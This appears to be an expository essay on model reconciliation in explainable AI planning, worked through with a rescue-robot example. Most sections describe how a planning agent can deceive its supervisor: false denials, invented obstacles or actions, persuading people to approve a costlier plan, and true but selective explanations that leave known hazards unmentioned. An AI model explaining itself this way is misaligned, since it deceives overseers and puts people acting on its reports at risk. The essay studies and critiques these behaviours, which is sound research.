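# Misleading, selective and deceptive explanations by AI planning agents

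## Planning models and explanation as model reconciliation

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs work out a course of action before taking it. Such a program, called a planner, takes a description of the situation, the available actions and the goal, and returns a sequence of actions that leads from the situation to the goal. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, lists self-driving cars, warehouse automation, energy grids, air traffic control and search and rescue among the uses of planning. A planning agent is a robot or piece of software that acts on such plans or recommends them to people.

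People who depend on a planning agent often want to know why it chose its plan. One way to answer, called model reconciliation, is to find and correct the mistaken belief that makes the plan look wrong to them. The idea dates from 2017, and *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) applies it to agents that learn by trial and error.

In model reconciliation, people accept a plan because of what they believe after the agent corrects their model. A false correction can produce suitable beliefs just as a true one can, and so can a true correction that the agent chose because it was convenient. The honest version has to be explained first because the dishonest ones are small alterations to it.

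### What a planner works with

A planning model is a formal description of a task. In their textbook *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) define it with five parts: the facts that can be true or false, the actions, the starting state, the goal, and the cost of each action. A state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment, and any fact not in the set counts as false.

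Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. The planner computes the result of an action by taking the current set of facts, removing those the action makes false and adding those it makes true.

A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and a valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan costs less. More than one plan can be optimal. These definitions belong to classical planning, the simplest branch of the field, which assumes that the agent can see everything relevant, that only the agent changes the world, and that every action has one certain outcome.

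Notice that "optimal" always means optimal in some model. Alter a single fact and a different plan may come out cheapest.

### A robot, a pool and four routes

Suppose a robot in a damaged building has to reach a pool. Route A has a cost of 3 and route B a cost of 5, and both pass through door D. Route E has a cost of 4, but the robot can use it only if a certain wall has collapsed. Route C goes through the pump room and has a cost of 8. Rubble on a route adds 7 to its cost because the robot has to clear a way through.

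The robot's supervisor is outside with a map. The map shows door D, an intact wall and no rubble, so the supervisor expects the robot to take A.

The building no longer matches the map. There is rubble on A, B and E, and the wall has come down, but door D is where it should be. The robot's model includes all of this and gives A a cost of 10, B a cost of 12 and E a cost of 11, while C still has a cost of 8. The robot therefore heads for the pump room by a route that looks to the supervisor nearly three times as costly as the obvious one.

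Both parties have reasoned soundly, but about different problems. The same thing happens in the search-and-reconnaissance scenario that Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021) use for their experiments in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. A robot and its commander start with the same blueprint of a building, but their models of it diverge as the robot finds fallen walls and debris that the commander cannot see.

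### Answering "why this plan?"

Earlier systems mostly explained a plan by giving its rationale in terms of the planner's own model. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) called this a soliloquy. Such an explanation may satisfy a developer who knows how the system works internally, but it does little for the supervisor, who already knows that C leads to the pool and costs 8. The supervisor doesn't understand why the robot passed over A, and a description of C doesn't explain that.

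They proposed working with two models at once. The agent's model is the one the agent plans with and takes to be true. The mental model is the agent's representation of how the person pictures the agent's task. The agent never has the person's actual beliefs, only an estimate of them in its own notation. Sreedharan and colleagues write in the 2021 paper that there is "no PDDL inside the human's head", referring to the standard language for writing planning models.

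They also point out that the agent's model may not match the world. In this literature, a correction counts as "true" if it agrees with the agent's model, so an agent with a faulty sensor can mislead people while following every rule of honest explanation. In the pool example, the robot's model is correct.

An explanation, then, is a set of changes to the mental model. Let R stand for the agent's model, H for the mental model and X for the set of changes. Write cost(π, M) for the cost of plan π in model M, counting it as infinite if π fails there, and best(M) for the cost of an optimal plan in M. X explains π when two conditions hold:

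- cost(π, R) = best(R)
- cost(π, H + X) = best(H + X)

The first condition is that the plan is the agent's best. The second, completeness, is that the person can think of no plan with a lower cost once they have accepted the changes. A foil is the alternative plan someone has in mind when they ask "why this plan?", such as the supervisor's route A. An agent could settle for beating that one foil, but completeness requires its plan to do at least as well as every foil the person could think of. The 2017 paper defined an explanation more loosely, as any update that narrows the gap between the plan's cost and the best cost in the person's model, and listed completeness as a desirable extra. By 2021, completeness was part of the definition.

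The second condition depends only on what the person will believe, not on R. A separate rule keeps the explanation truthful by requiring every change to either add something the agent's model contains or remove something it lacks. Both papers note that without this rule, a planner could produce "explanations" that are untrue according to its own model.

### How much to tell

The supervisor's map and the robot's model differ on four facts: rubble on A, rubble on B, rubble on E, and the collapsed wall. The simplest honest policy is to report all four. Such a report, which lists every difference between the two models, is called the full model patch. It is always complete, because it leaves the person with the agent's own model, and it takes almost no computing. But it can be long, because two models of a real task can differ in many ways that have no bearing on the plan being explained.

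Chakraborti and colleagues also define a version that reports only the differences concerning actions in the plan, and show that it can fail. In the pool example, the robot's reasons for taking route C all concern the routes it did not take. The two models agree about C itself, so the robot would have nothing to report and the supervisor would still expect A.

A better approach is to find the minimally complete explanation (MCE), the smallest set of true changes to the supervisor's model that makes C the best route. Reporting the rubble on A alone is not enough, because the supervisor will then prefer B at a cost of 5. Reporting the rubble on both A and B raises their costs to 10 and 12. The supervisor still thinks the wall is standing and so rules out E, which leaves C as the best route at 8. No other pair of facts works, because A and B each look better than C until the supervisor hears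 about the rubble on that route.

However, an MCE can fail when the person learns another true fact. Suppose the supervisor later hears, correctly, that the wall has collapsed. Route E now seems usable and free of rubble, at a cost of 4, so the robot's choice looks wrong again. The minimally monotonic explanation (MME) is the smallest set of true changes that keeps the plan optimal whatever further true facts the person learns. Here, it consists of the rubble on A, B and E. If the supervisor knows about all three and then learns about the wall, they will see that E would cost 11, and the robot's choice will still look optimal.

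| What the supervisor believes | A | B | E | C | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original map | 3 | 5 | unusable | 8 | A |
| Rubble on A | 10 | 5 | unusable | 8 | B |
| Rubble on A and B (the MCE) | 10 | 12 | unusable | 8 | C |
| The MCE, then the collapsed wall | 10 | 12 | 4 | 8 | E |
| Rubble on A, B and E (the MME) | 10 | 12 | unusable | 8 | C |
| All four facts (the full patch) | 10 | 12 | 11 | 8 | C |

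With four facts to tell or withhold, there are sixteen possible honest reports, counting silence as one. Only three of them, the MCE, the MME and the full patch, leave the supervisor satisfied with C. Telling the supervisor more facts does not always lead to more agreement, so an agent that wants agreement has to choose which facts to tell.

In the pool example the MCE is a subset of the MME, but this is not always so. The standard counterexample in the literature is the Fetch, a real warehouse robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. Someone who knows none of this wonders why the robot tucks its arm. The MCE is the single fact that moving requires a tucked arm. But if the person then learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, the plan seems to lack a step, because they still do not know that tucking the arm lowers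 the torso. The MME leaves out the fact in the MCE and contains two others, that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it.

An MCE is never larger than an MME, but the same plan can have several of either. The definition doesn't specify which one to give, so something else in the agent's design must determine which true explanation the person hears.

### Finding the explanation

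To find a minimally complete explanation (MCE), the planner starts from the person's current mental model and corrects it one change at a time, trying smaller sets of changes before larger ones. After each change it solves the planning problem again, and it stops once its plan is optimal in the corrected model. To find a minimally monotonic explanation (MME), it starts from its own model and removes facts, looking for the largest set it can leave out such that the plan stays optimal no matter which of them the person knows. Whatever remains is the MME.

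Sreedharan and colleagues tested both searches in 2021 on benchmark tasks, after randomly deleting parts of the planning model to make a "human" version. In a planetary rover task, the full patch had ten changes, while the MCE and the MME each had one or two. In a block-stacking task, also with ten differences, MCEs had two or three changes and MMEs three to five. In a logistics task, the explanations were little or no shorter than the full patch, because they needed four or five of the five differences. Honest explanations are also slow to compute. In the block-stacking task, the search for an MCE took 2 to 19 seconds with three differences and 48 seconds to almost two hours with ten.

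### What the method takes for granted

The agent needs the user's mental model for this calculation. Chakraborti and colleagues conceded in 2017 that the agent would have to learn it, then set the problem aside. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls it unrealistic to assume that an assistive robot already has this model, since people don't want to list everything they believe about a robot. Its system uses a language model to predict how the user's model differs from the robot's, based on the user's question and the robot's own data.

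Planning researchers address this by having the agent keep several candidate mental models and look for one explanation that works in all of them. Suppose the robot cannot tell whether the supervisor knows about the wall. The two-fact MCE works only if the supervisor does not know, so a cautious robot must also mention the rubble on E. Alternatively, it can ask about the wall and stop at two facts if the supervisor did not know about it. Asking is a sensible way to keep the explanation short, but it means that the robot tells the supervisor less after learning that the supervisor is wrong about something.

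The method also assumes that people plan as well as the planner does. The supervisor must see at once that C was not the best route before hearing about the rubble and that it is the best afterwards. This is easy with four routes but not with thousands of possible plans, and Sreedharan and colleagues suggest requiring only that the plan come close to the best one in the person's model.

In one of their experiments, 27 participants judged a simulated robot's plans on twelve maps and could ask for corrections to their own map, for a small points penalty. Those who asked mostly judged the plan correctly. The theory predicts that people will ask when the plan looks suboptimal on their map, but in about 40% of such cases they did not ask. They also asked about a third of the time when the plan was already optimal on their map and the theory predicts no question. The researchers attributed the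 missing questions mainly to the limits of human inference, though the penalty may also have discouraged some people from asking.

In a companion experiment, participants gave the explanations. Twelve people who could say as much as they liked mostly gave the full patch. Ten others, told to use as little information as possible, mostly produced MCEs. This is modest evidence that the definitions describe explanations people naturally give, since the groups were small and the instructions steered everyone towards marking changes on a map.

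Finally, the method assumes that the person believes what the agent tells them. H + X adds whatever the agent asserts directly to the person's mental model. The 2017 paper allows that a person might argue back and get the robot to revise its own model, but the calculation doesn't represent doubt. The map experiment also gave participants little reason to doubt the robot. Every correction came from the robot's actual model, and a majority of participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown during the experiment.

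### False, selective and unfaithful explanations

An explanation can mislead by being false, selective or unfaithful, and the word "lie" blurs the differences. A false explanation contradicts the agent's model. *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?* describes an agent that denies parts of its model, as the robot would if it told the supervisor that door D does not exist. A selective explanation states only truths but omits some that matter to the listener, as the two-fact MCE does if the supervisor has people working near the fallen wall. An unfaithful explanation doesn't report what produced the decision. If the robot took C because of a fixed instruction to go through the pump room, what it said about rubble could be true even though the rubble played no part in the choice. In the textbook, Sreedharan and colleagues grant that one could call all three lying, but reserve the word for cases where the agent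 communicates what it knows to be false.

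## How the same algorithm produces false explanations

The 2017 paper that introduced model reconciliation requires explanations to be compatible with the planner's own model. At the end of the paper, Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this requirement, the planner could deceive the person with "alternative explanations" that are false according to that model. They grant that this raises ethical concerns, and add that researchers have paid very little attention to white lies and to how explanations, excuses and lies are related.

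Two of the paper's authors, Tathagata Chakraborti and Subbarao Kambhampati, worked out the idea in 2019 in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, which starts from an honest explanation and removes its constraints one by one. First, the search no longer has to move toward the agent's own model. Then the changes no longer have to be true, and finally the plan no longer has to be the agent's best. The 2019 paper gives practical motives for lying: a lie might help the team, or it might be shorter than the truth, easier to explain or more likely to be accepted.

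### Where the search enforces honesty

To search through planning models, a program needs them in a form it can edit. The 2017 paper represents each model as a list of small statements, such as "the starting state includes door D" or "moving requires a tucked arm". An edit adds or removes one statement.

The search program has two parts. One proposes edits to the supervisor's list, and it may add only items that are on the robot's list and remove only items that are not. The other stops the search once the robot's plan is optimal under the edited list. Only the limits on edits keep the explanation honest, because the stopping check works just as well when the edited list is full of falsehoods.

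Most later work keeps the restriction. Sarwar, for example, describes model reconciliation as transferring the fewest necessary updates from the agent's model to the user's, and an agent cannot transfer a fact its model does not contain.

In the pool example, the honest search can never generate the statement "there is no door D", because door D is in the robot's model. A designer has to change which statements the search can generate before the robot can say this.

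### Denying what is there

The smallest such change is to give the search a different target. Reconciliation normally moves the mental model towards the agent's model. Chakraborti and Kambhampati instead use an empty model, one with no statements, as the target. The rule for proposing edits can stay the same, but the target contains nothing to add, so the search can only delete statements. Everything the robot tells the supervisor is then a denial. Some denials may be true, if the supervisor believes in something that isn't there. When the robot denies something that its own model contains, the paper calls this a lie of omission.

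Suppose the robot tells the supervisor that there is no door D and, in the paper's version, adds that the map seems to be wrong. The supervisor rules out routes A and B, which both pass through the door, and also rules out E, believing that the wall is still standing. That leaves C, at a cost of 8. This false explanation justifies the robot's route with one change, while a true one needs two.

A plan can look better to someone who knows less. A supervisor who knows only about route C accepts it. If they learn about door D and the routes behind it, they prefer A. If they then learn about the rubble as well, they return to C. The real supervisor is at the middle stage, with a map that shows the door but not the rubble. The robot can restore agreement by reporting the rubble or by removing the door from the map, which returns the supervisor to the first stage.

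In the paper, the agent works out the minimally complete explanation (MCE) and the minimally monotonic explanation (MME) for an imaginary listener who starts with no expectations. It can lie by omission when the real person's mental model falls between the two, meaning the person knows more than the MCE would have told them but less than they would need for the plan to look right whatever else they learned.

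Often no lie of omission exists. If the robot's plan used a lift the supervisor had never heard of, a denial could not add the lift to the supervisor's model, so the plan would still look impossible. When a lie of omission does exist, it is the easiest kind of lie to compute, because the search has a fixed target and the agent doesn't have to make anything up.

The name is unfortunate. In everyday speech a lie of omission means leaving something unsaid, whereas this robot says something flatly false. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, reviews what most philosophers require of a lie. The speaker must make a statement to someone, believe it to be false, and intend the listener to believe it. The listener need not be taken in. Heidenreich finds that a definition by Sakama and colleagues meets all these conditions. Written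 out in words, agent i lies to agent j about p when:

- i tells j that p
- i believes that p is false
- i intends j to believe p

"There is no door D" fits the definition if we treat the robot's model as its beliefs and the purpose of its search as its intention. Heidenreich lists withholding information separately, as deliberately not offering something that would correct a false belief. The planning literature has not distinguished the two. In their textbook, Sreedharan and colleagues first use "lies by omission" for short explanations that rely on a person's existing mistakes, and soon afterwards for lies that remove facts from the model.

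### Asserting what is not there

To produce a lie of commission, Chakraborti and Kambhampati let the search aim for any model in a large space of possible ones instead of a fixed target, so it can add statements that the agent's own model lacks. In the pool scene, the robot says that rubble is blocking door D, but in its own model the doorway is clear and the rubble lies further along the two routes.

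If clearing the doorway costs the robot 7, the same as clearing any other rubble, the supervisor now calculates a cost of 10 for A and 12 for B, as the robot does. This single change makes C the best route again. The lie gives the supervisor the right costs for A and B but the wrong location for the rubble, which may do no harm unless the supervisor sends a crew to clear the doorway.

*(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2019) uses almost the same lie as its example of a white lie. A rescuer takes a roundabout path, and a teammate with an old map asks why. Reporting one heap of rubble doesn't explain the path, because the teammate can think of a way round it. The rescuer would have to report every heap. Falsely saying that the door is blocked explains the path in one message, and the team may have little capacity for messages during a rescue.

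The lies of commission that the search can find depend on how the space of models is defined. *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?* builds the space from the statements in the agent's model and in the mental model. Taken literally, this would exclude the blocked door, because neither model has rubble there. The textbook's definition is clearer, and allows any edit that introduces no new kinds of fact and no new actions. The robot can already represent rubble and door D, so the search can add rubble in that doorway. The space is still finite, though much larger than the one an honest search has to cover.

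The table below sets both lies beside the honest MCE.

| What the supervisor believes | A | B | E | C | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubble on A and B (the MCE) | 10 | 12 | unusable | 8 | C |
| No door D | unusable | unusable | unusable | 8 | C |
| Rubble at door D | 10 | 12 | unusable | 8 | C |
| No door D, then the collapsed wall | unusable | unusable | 4 | 8 | E |
| Rubble at door D, then the collapsed wall | 10 | 12 | 4 | 8 | E |
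| No door D and rubble on E, then the collapsed wall | unusable | unusable | 11 | 8 | C |

The two lies and the honest MCE all fail if the supervisor walks round the building and sees the collapsed wall, because Route E then seems open at a cost of 4 and the trip through the pump room looks wrong again. A supervisor who starts to doubt the plan after seeing the wall has therefore learned that the robot left something out, but not whether it lied.

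A robot that expects the supervisor to find the wall can prepare by denying that door D exists and truthfully reporting rubble on E. When the supervisor later sees the wall, they will give E a cost of 11 and stay with C until they find door D. This explanation takes two statements, one false and one true, while the honest MME takes three.

### How the description of the task affects the label

*(How) Can AI Bots Lie?* remarks in passing that the same lie can count as omission or commission, depending on how the designer has specified the agent's model. Planning models treat anything not listed as false, so a designer can record the state of a doorway in two ways. Suppose a robot falsely tells its supervisor that there is rubble at door D. If the model lists rubble wherever there is rubble, the robot adds an entry, and the lie is one of commission. If the model instead has an entry saying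 "door D is clear", the robot removes that entry, and the lie is one of omission.

Conversely, denying that door D exists removes an entry from a map that lists doors but adds one to a map that lists stretches of solid wall.

Real planning models mix the two styles. *Automated Extension of Narrative Planning Domains with Antonymic Operators* (Porteous, Lindsay and colleagues, 2015) uses a planning model of the Aladdin story that has entries for both "single" and "married". It also has an entry for loving someone, but none for not loving them. Someone who falsely calls Jasmine single has to add an entry, while someone who falsely says that she doesn't love Aladdin only has to remove one.

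So the distinction matters to a programmer, because it affects how much the agent has to search, but it is a poor guide to how bad a lie is. It would also make a poor safety rule. An agent forbidden to add anything absent from its model could still deny the door, and rewriting the model in the other style would change which lies the same rule prevented.

### Inventing objects and actions

So far the robot has built its lies from things that it or the supervisor already knew about. The 2019 paper then describes an agent that can invent new ones. In the paper's joking version of the pool scene, the robot tells the supervisor to flee because there is a Wumpus in the area. The Wumpus is a monster from a simple cave game that AI courses use as a teaching example, and the supervisor, who "happens to be a planning person", believes the robot. Neither party's model included monsters, so the robot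 had to extend the language in which it describes the task to tell this lie.

An agent that can invent anything needs to know which inventions people will believe. The paper suggests using a theory of how planning models change over time. It cites *Maintaining Evolving Domain Models*, in which Bryce, Benton and Boldt describe Marshal, a system that helps people keep a planning model up to date as the world changes. Marshal treats the correct model as hidden and changing in partly random ways, and it questions the people who maintain the model. A dishonest agent could use a similar theory to limit its inventions to things that do happen. For example, it could claim that a door in a damaged building had jammed or a corridor had flooded, but not that a staircase had moved to another floor.

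The other suggestion comes from computer storytelling. To let interactive stories depart from their original plot, Porteous and colleagues wrote ANTON, a program that adds new actions to a story's planning model. ANTON works out what each action requires, removes and brings about, then looks for changes that no action can reverse. In the Aladdin model, people can fall in love and marry, but no action lets them fall out of love or separate. ANTON creates each missing action and requires the state it reverses, so only married people can use the reverse of "marry". To name the new action, it looks up antonyms in several online dictionaries and thesauruses and adds up their votes. For "marry", "divorce" scored 5, while "separate" and "dissociate" scored 2 each.

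A rescue robot's model might have an action for draining a flooded room but none for flooding one. The same method would add the missing action, and the robot could then explain its route by falsely claiming that the corridor behind door D had flooded. The supervisor would probably find this easy to believe, since it fits everything they already know about the building.

Language models make it much easier to invent plausible actions and facts, and the textbook mentions them as a source of both. *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?* (Caglar, Belhaj and colleagues, 2023) explains that an ordinary search treats every set of edits that passes its test as equally good, however strange, while a language model trained on many descriptions of everyday life can estimate which edits are likely. The paper reports tests of this on an honest task, repairing faulty planning models. In one arrangement,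 the search collected edits that worked and the language model picked the most likely. In another, the language model ranked up to 20 edits by likelihood and the search tried them in that order.

A lying agent could use either arrangement equally well. The search would ensure that the lie justifies the plan, and the language model would ensure that the lie sounds normal. Caglar and colleagues, including Chakraborti, recognized this but chose not to study it because they saw "little reason for building systems that can lie more effectively". They also gave a less comforting, technical reason, which was that lying did not need separate study because the model reconciliation formulation already makes it possible.

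### Persuasion without the agent's model

In every case so far, C was the robot's best route, so the supervisor was right to accept the plan despite having false beliefs about the building. The textbook similarly defines white lies as simpler, partly untrue explanations that an agent gives for optimal behaviour when the full explanation would take too long.

*(How) Can AI Bots Lie?* then asks why the plan should have to be optimal for the agent at all. Nothing in the search depends on it. The paper defines what it calls the persuasion process, which takes only two inputs, the person's mental model H and the plan π. It returns an altered mental model H′ such that:

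- cost(π, H′) = best(H′)

An honest explanation must meet this condition too, but it must also justify a plan that is optimal in the agent's model R, using only changes that agree with R. The persuasion process does not use R at all. The agent can make persuasion even easier by addressing only the foils the person has raised.

If all the rubble is cleared from the building and everything else stays the same, including the collapsed wall, the costs in the robot's model are 3 for A, 4 for E, 5 for B and 8 for C. The robot still heads for the pump room because an operator has told it always to pass through there.

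No honest explanation can justify route C by its cost. The supervisor's map and the robot's model now differ only about the wall. If the robot says nothing, the supervisor prefers A, which costs 3. If it reports the wall, the supervisor sees that E would cost 4 and still prefers A. The honest search therefore runs out of edits and correctly finds no explanation.

The robot can still say that there is no door D. The supervisor crosses off A and B, believes that the wall rules out E, and concludes that C is the best route available. They approve a plan that costs 8 when they could have had one that costs 3.

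A designer who has already lifted the restriction on edits needs to do very little more to reach this point. The search that Chakraborti and colleagues published in 2017 takes the plan as an input. By definition, the plan is supposed to be optimal in the agent's model, but the search never checks this, so the designer can run the same program on a worse plan.

A persuading agent of this kind may tell the truth, because the process can return a true statement as readily as a false one if it makes the plan look best. This resembles what Heidenreich, following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, lists as bullshit, a statement that the speaker neither believes nor disbelieves. The match is loose because the robot's model does contain door D, although the model has no influence on what the robot says.

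### Why the test for a good explanation cannot detect a lie

The robot denies door D in both buildings. In one, rubble lies on A, B and E, and C is the best route. In the other there is no rubble, and C costs 5 more than the best route. The supervisor has the same map, sees the same plan and hears the same sentence in both cases. The completeness condition uses only the supervisor's mental model, the plan and the changes that the robot asserts, so the explanation passes in both. No other calculation on those three inputs could tell the two cases apart, because the buildings differ only in R, which the supervisor doesn't have.

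In their 2020 survey, *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati describe an explanation as something that lets a person work through the planning problem and verify the answer. The supervisor can verify that C is the best route in a building without door D. The argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion follows from the premises. But a valid argument can have false premises, and the supervisor got the crucial one, that the building has no door D, from the robot.

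Other standard marks of a good explanation don't rule out the lie either. The survey takes three from Tim Miller's review of what AI researchers can learn about explanation from the social sciences. Good explanations are social, in that they respond to what the listener expects; selective, in that they pick out a few causes from many; and contrastive, in that they show why this happened and not something else. "There is no door D" responds to the supervisor's belief that there is a shorter way, picks out a single fact, and rules out both A and B. It meets all three criteria at least as well as the truth does. Conciseness is also a criterion in the 2017 paper, and the lie is more concise because it needs one change while the truth needs two.

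This result is awkward for designers because conciseness is a reasonable goal. Without the restriction on edits, a program that looks for the shortest explanation will choose the false denial about the door over the true explanation about the two heaps of rubble, even if nobody designed it to prefer falsehoods.

Restoring the restriction makes the agent sincere, but a sincere agent can still be wrong. If the robot's camera missed door D, the robot could deny that the door exists and not be lying. Similarly, in Heidenreich's example, an estate agent who mistakenly believes that a flat has been renovated is not lying when telling a customer so.

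*Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) gives a formal account of reconciliation that separates what is true from what the agent knows. It covers agents with incomplete knowledge or false beliefs, and it allows the user and the agent to correct each other's models. Such an account can at least express the difference between a robot that lies and one that is mistaken, which the completeness condition cannot do because it refers to neither the world nor the agent's model.

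### Whether someone has to program the lie

In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati conclude that deception of this kind is feasible within model reconciliation but "has to be explicitly programmed", so somebody must have had a motive for building it in. Their companion paper contrasts this with the more familiar worry that designers will describe a goal badly and get an agent that pursues the wrong thing. With programmed deception, the agent might lie even if the designers described the team's goal perfectly, because they had decided that lying served it. Chakraborti and Kambhampati therefore argue that a better algorithm won't solve the problem, and that people need to settle the ethics of how humans and machines should deal with each other.

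This is correct for the published algorithm. With the restriction on edits in place, the search cannot produce "there is no door D" however long it runs. But this is only limited reassurance, because it takes little programming to make the algorithm produce false explanations. According to the companion paper, all the behaviours it discusses come from slightly modified versions of algorithms that Chakraborti had already developed for helpful purposes. For false explanations, the modification is mostly the removal of the restriction on edits.

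The reassurance also covers only systems that have such a restriction. The 2020 survey describes a method in which the agent keeps no explicit mental model. Instead, it learns from people's reactions which pieces of information make a step in a plan seem reasonable to them, and uses this to decide what to say. The survey warns that explanations from such an agent may stop being true and become whatever users find satisfying. In the version described, the agent still selects from facts in its own model, so it would not yet invent anything, but it learns only what people accept, not whether an explanation is accurate.

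Agents built on language models can say something false without a reconciliation search. In *Trilemma* (2026), 41 of the 135 agents that pursued a contested task made false claims in the negotiations over it.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati make one exception to the remark about explicit programming. In a footnote, they say that an agent that looks for the shortest true explanation will routinely leave things out, even if no designer decided that it should.

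## True but partial explanations and plans chosen to match expectations

An agent that never says anything false can still leave people with false beliefs. It can correct only those of their mistakes that make its plan look wrong, or choose a plan that fits their mistakes and say nothing. Both can happen even with the restriction on edits in place.

### Errors that the shortest explanation leaves behind

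In the pool example, the minimally complete explanation (MCE) leaves the supervisor believing that the wall is standing and that route E is free of rubble. As long as the supervisor thinks the wall blocks E, the mistake about the rubble does not affect what the supervisor does.

Then the supervisor walks round the building and sees the collapsed wall. In the version in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, the supervisor asks why the robot didn't come in that way, and the robot replies that this area is blocked too. But suppose the supervisor doesn't ask, and a colleague also has to get to the pool. The supervisor now gives E a cost of 4, half the cost of going through the pump room, and sends the colleague that way. The colleague runs into the rubble, and if it slows people as much as robots, the trip costs 11. Everything the robot said was true, but it knew about the rubble on E all along and didn't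 mention it.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati acknowledge that an agent giving the shortest possible explanation leaves in place misconceptions it knows the person has, and the person then makes decisions using a model that is only partly true.

The minimally monotonic explanation (MME) would have prevented this accident, because it includes the rubble on E. But it doesn't mention that the wall is gone, since it covers only facts that bear on the plan being explained. A supervisor who has heard the MME could still tell a colleague to shelter beside the wall, or assume that a storeroom just beyond it can't be reached. If the robot's next task takes it through the gap, the new plan will look impossible to the supervisor and need its own explanation.

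MMEs are safer than MCEs, but they can also take much longer to find. Chakraborti and colleagues timed both searches on a planetary rover task in 2017. Finding an MME took between 34 and 63 minutes, while finding an MCE took less than two. In a logistics task, however, the MME search was faster.

### Choosing between true explanations

When a plan has several MCEs, some are better for the listener than others. *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?* uses a slightly different building from the one described here, and its robot can choose between two explanations, each reporting two heaps of rubble. The robot gives the one that stops being valid when the wall is discovered, although the other is also an MME and would have remained valid.

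The algorithm published in 2017 first tries changes that concern the robot's plan or the plan the person expects. If several equally short candidates remain, it picks one at random. A designer could easily add a rule that prefers an MCE that is also an MME, but the rule would help only when such an explanation exists.

MMEs aren't unique either, because an explanation can leave out one reason when another is enough. Suppose there is no rubble and the wall is intact, but behind door D are a gas leak and a live cable, either of which would stop the robot. Both A and B go through that door. The robot can justify choosing the pump room by mentioning only the gas or only the cable, and each one-fact explanation is both an MCE and an MME. A supervisor who hears only about the cable may switch off the power and send someone into the gas.

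So the agent needs some way to rank true facts. Chakraborti and Kambhampati suggest considering how important each difference between the models is to the person, then ask, without answering, whether an agent may use such preferences to give a "preferred" explanation in place of a more valid one. The answer depends largely on what "preferred" means. A supervisor with people in the building has good reason to want the gas mentioned first. But one who was responsible for maintaining the gas pipes might prefer to hear about the cable, and an agent that learned its ranking from users' satisfaction could learn to give that explanation.

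The ranking is easy to program. The 2017 search treats all corrections as equally important, but Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a designer can give each one its own penalty without changing the algorithm. If the gas leak has a low penalty and the cable a high one, the robot will always report the gas leak.

However, costs of this kind can't make the robot give a warning that isn't needed to explain its plan. In the original pool example, every complete explanation includes the rubble on A and on B. Those two facts are enough, so adding a third only raises the total, however low the designer sets its cost. The robot will never mention the rubble on E unless the designer also assigns a cost to the errors it leaves uncorrected.

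An agent can say even less if it answers only the question the person asked. In their textbook, Sreedharan and colleagues describe a version of the search that takes a list of foils (alternative plans) from the user and stops when the agent's plan is at least as good as each of them. If the supervisor asks "why not A?", the robot can report the rubble on A and stop, because A now costs 10 and C costs 8. The supervisor still thinks B costs 5 and can ask about it next. Sreedharan and colleagues expect a series of questions like this, but the supervisor then learns about a blocked route only if they think to ask about it.

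### Asking questions in order to say less

A robot that isn't sure whether the supervisor knows about the wall can mention the rubble on E to be safe, or ask about the wall and perhaps say less. Sreedharan and colleagues define the robustness of an explanation as the probability that it works, given the agent's uncertainty about the person's mental model. If the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the supervisor believes the wall is standing, the two-fact MCE has a robustness of 0.8. Mentioning the rubble on E raises this to 1, as does hearing from the supervisor that the map shows a wall.

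The textbook acknowledges that such questions "exploit the human's (lack of) knowledge", and that one could call this lying by omission in the everyday sense. *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?* describes the practice as worrying at first sight but legitimate by the usual standards for explanations.

However, asking can help a robot avoid telling people what they already know. In one of the textbook's examples, a robot is unsure about four points in its commander's mental model, which leaves sixteen possible models. An explanation that works for all sixteen has three statements, one of which the commander already knows. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that redundant information can annoy people and reduce their trust in the robot.

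The wording of a question also affects whether the person learns the truth from it. In another example, the robot asks the commander, "Are you aware that the path from P1 to P4 has collapsed?" The commander says yes, so the robot has nothing left to explain. Had the commander said no, the question itself would still have told them about the collapse. Asking "Does your map show a wall beside the pool?" doesn't tell the commander whether the wall exists. A designer who wanted short explanations without exploiting ignorance could allow only questions that state the true fact, or require the robot to correct any mistake that an answer reveals.

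### Whether selective explanation is a fault

People don't list every cause when they explain something, and their listeners wouldn't want them to. Chakraborti and colleagues call it "a very useful property" of MCEs that they can give different listeners different amounts of detail. They compare this to doctors telling patients less than they tell other doctors, and to schools teaching Newton's physics before Einstein's. *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?* makes the same point with a joke in which the supervisor demands the whole truth and the robot spends hours listing every heap of rubble and every fallen wall.

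These comparisons support leaving things out, but they don't support the rule an MCE uses to decide what to leave out. A doctor prescribing a drug will skip the biochemistry but warn the patient not to drink alcohol with it. An MCE would omit that warning because it doesn't help show that the drug is the best choice. The doctor includes it because the patient might drink that evening. Newton's physics goes seriously wrong only in conditions that school pupils don't face, and those who go on to study physics will learn the correction. But the supervisor may act on the error about route E the same afternoon, and nobody has arranged to correct it.

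The experiment in which people explained plans to a teammate doesn't settle the matter either, because the participants who mostly gave minimally complete explanations (MCEs) had been told to be brief.

A better rule would consider what the listener is going to do. The textbook distinguishes between a person's model of their own task and their model of the agent's task, and says that an agent working with people needs to estimate both. The search for an MCE uses only the person's model of the agent's task. An agent that also estimated the supervisor's model of their own task could check whether the supervisor's next plan depends on a mistake, and mention the rubble on E if it does. The agent would need to know much more about the supervisor, and it would still miss plans that the supervisor hadn't yet made. A simpler rule would be to report every known physical hazard, but this would make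 explanations longer.

### Explanations in terms the planner never used

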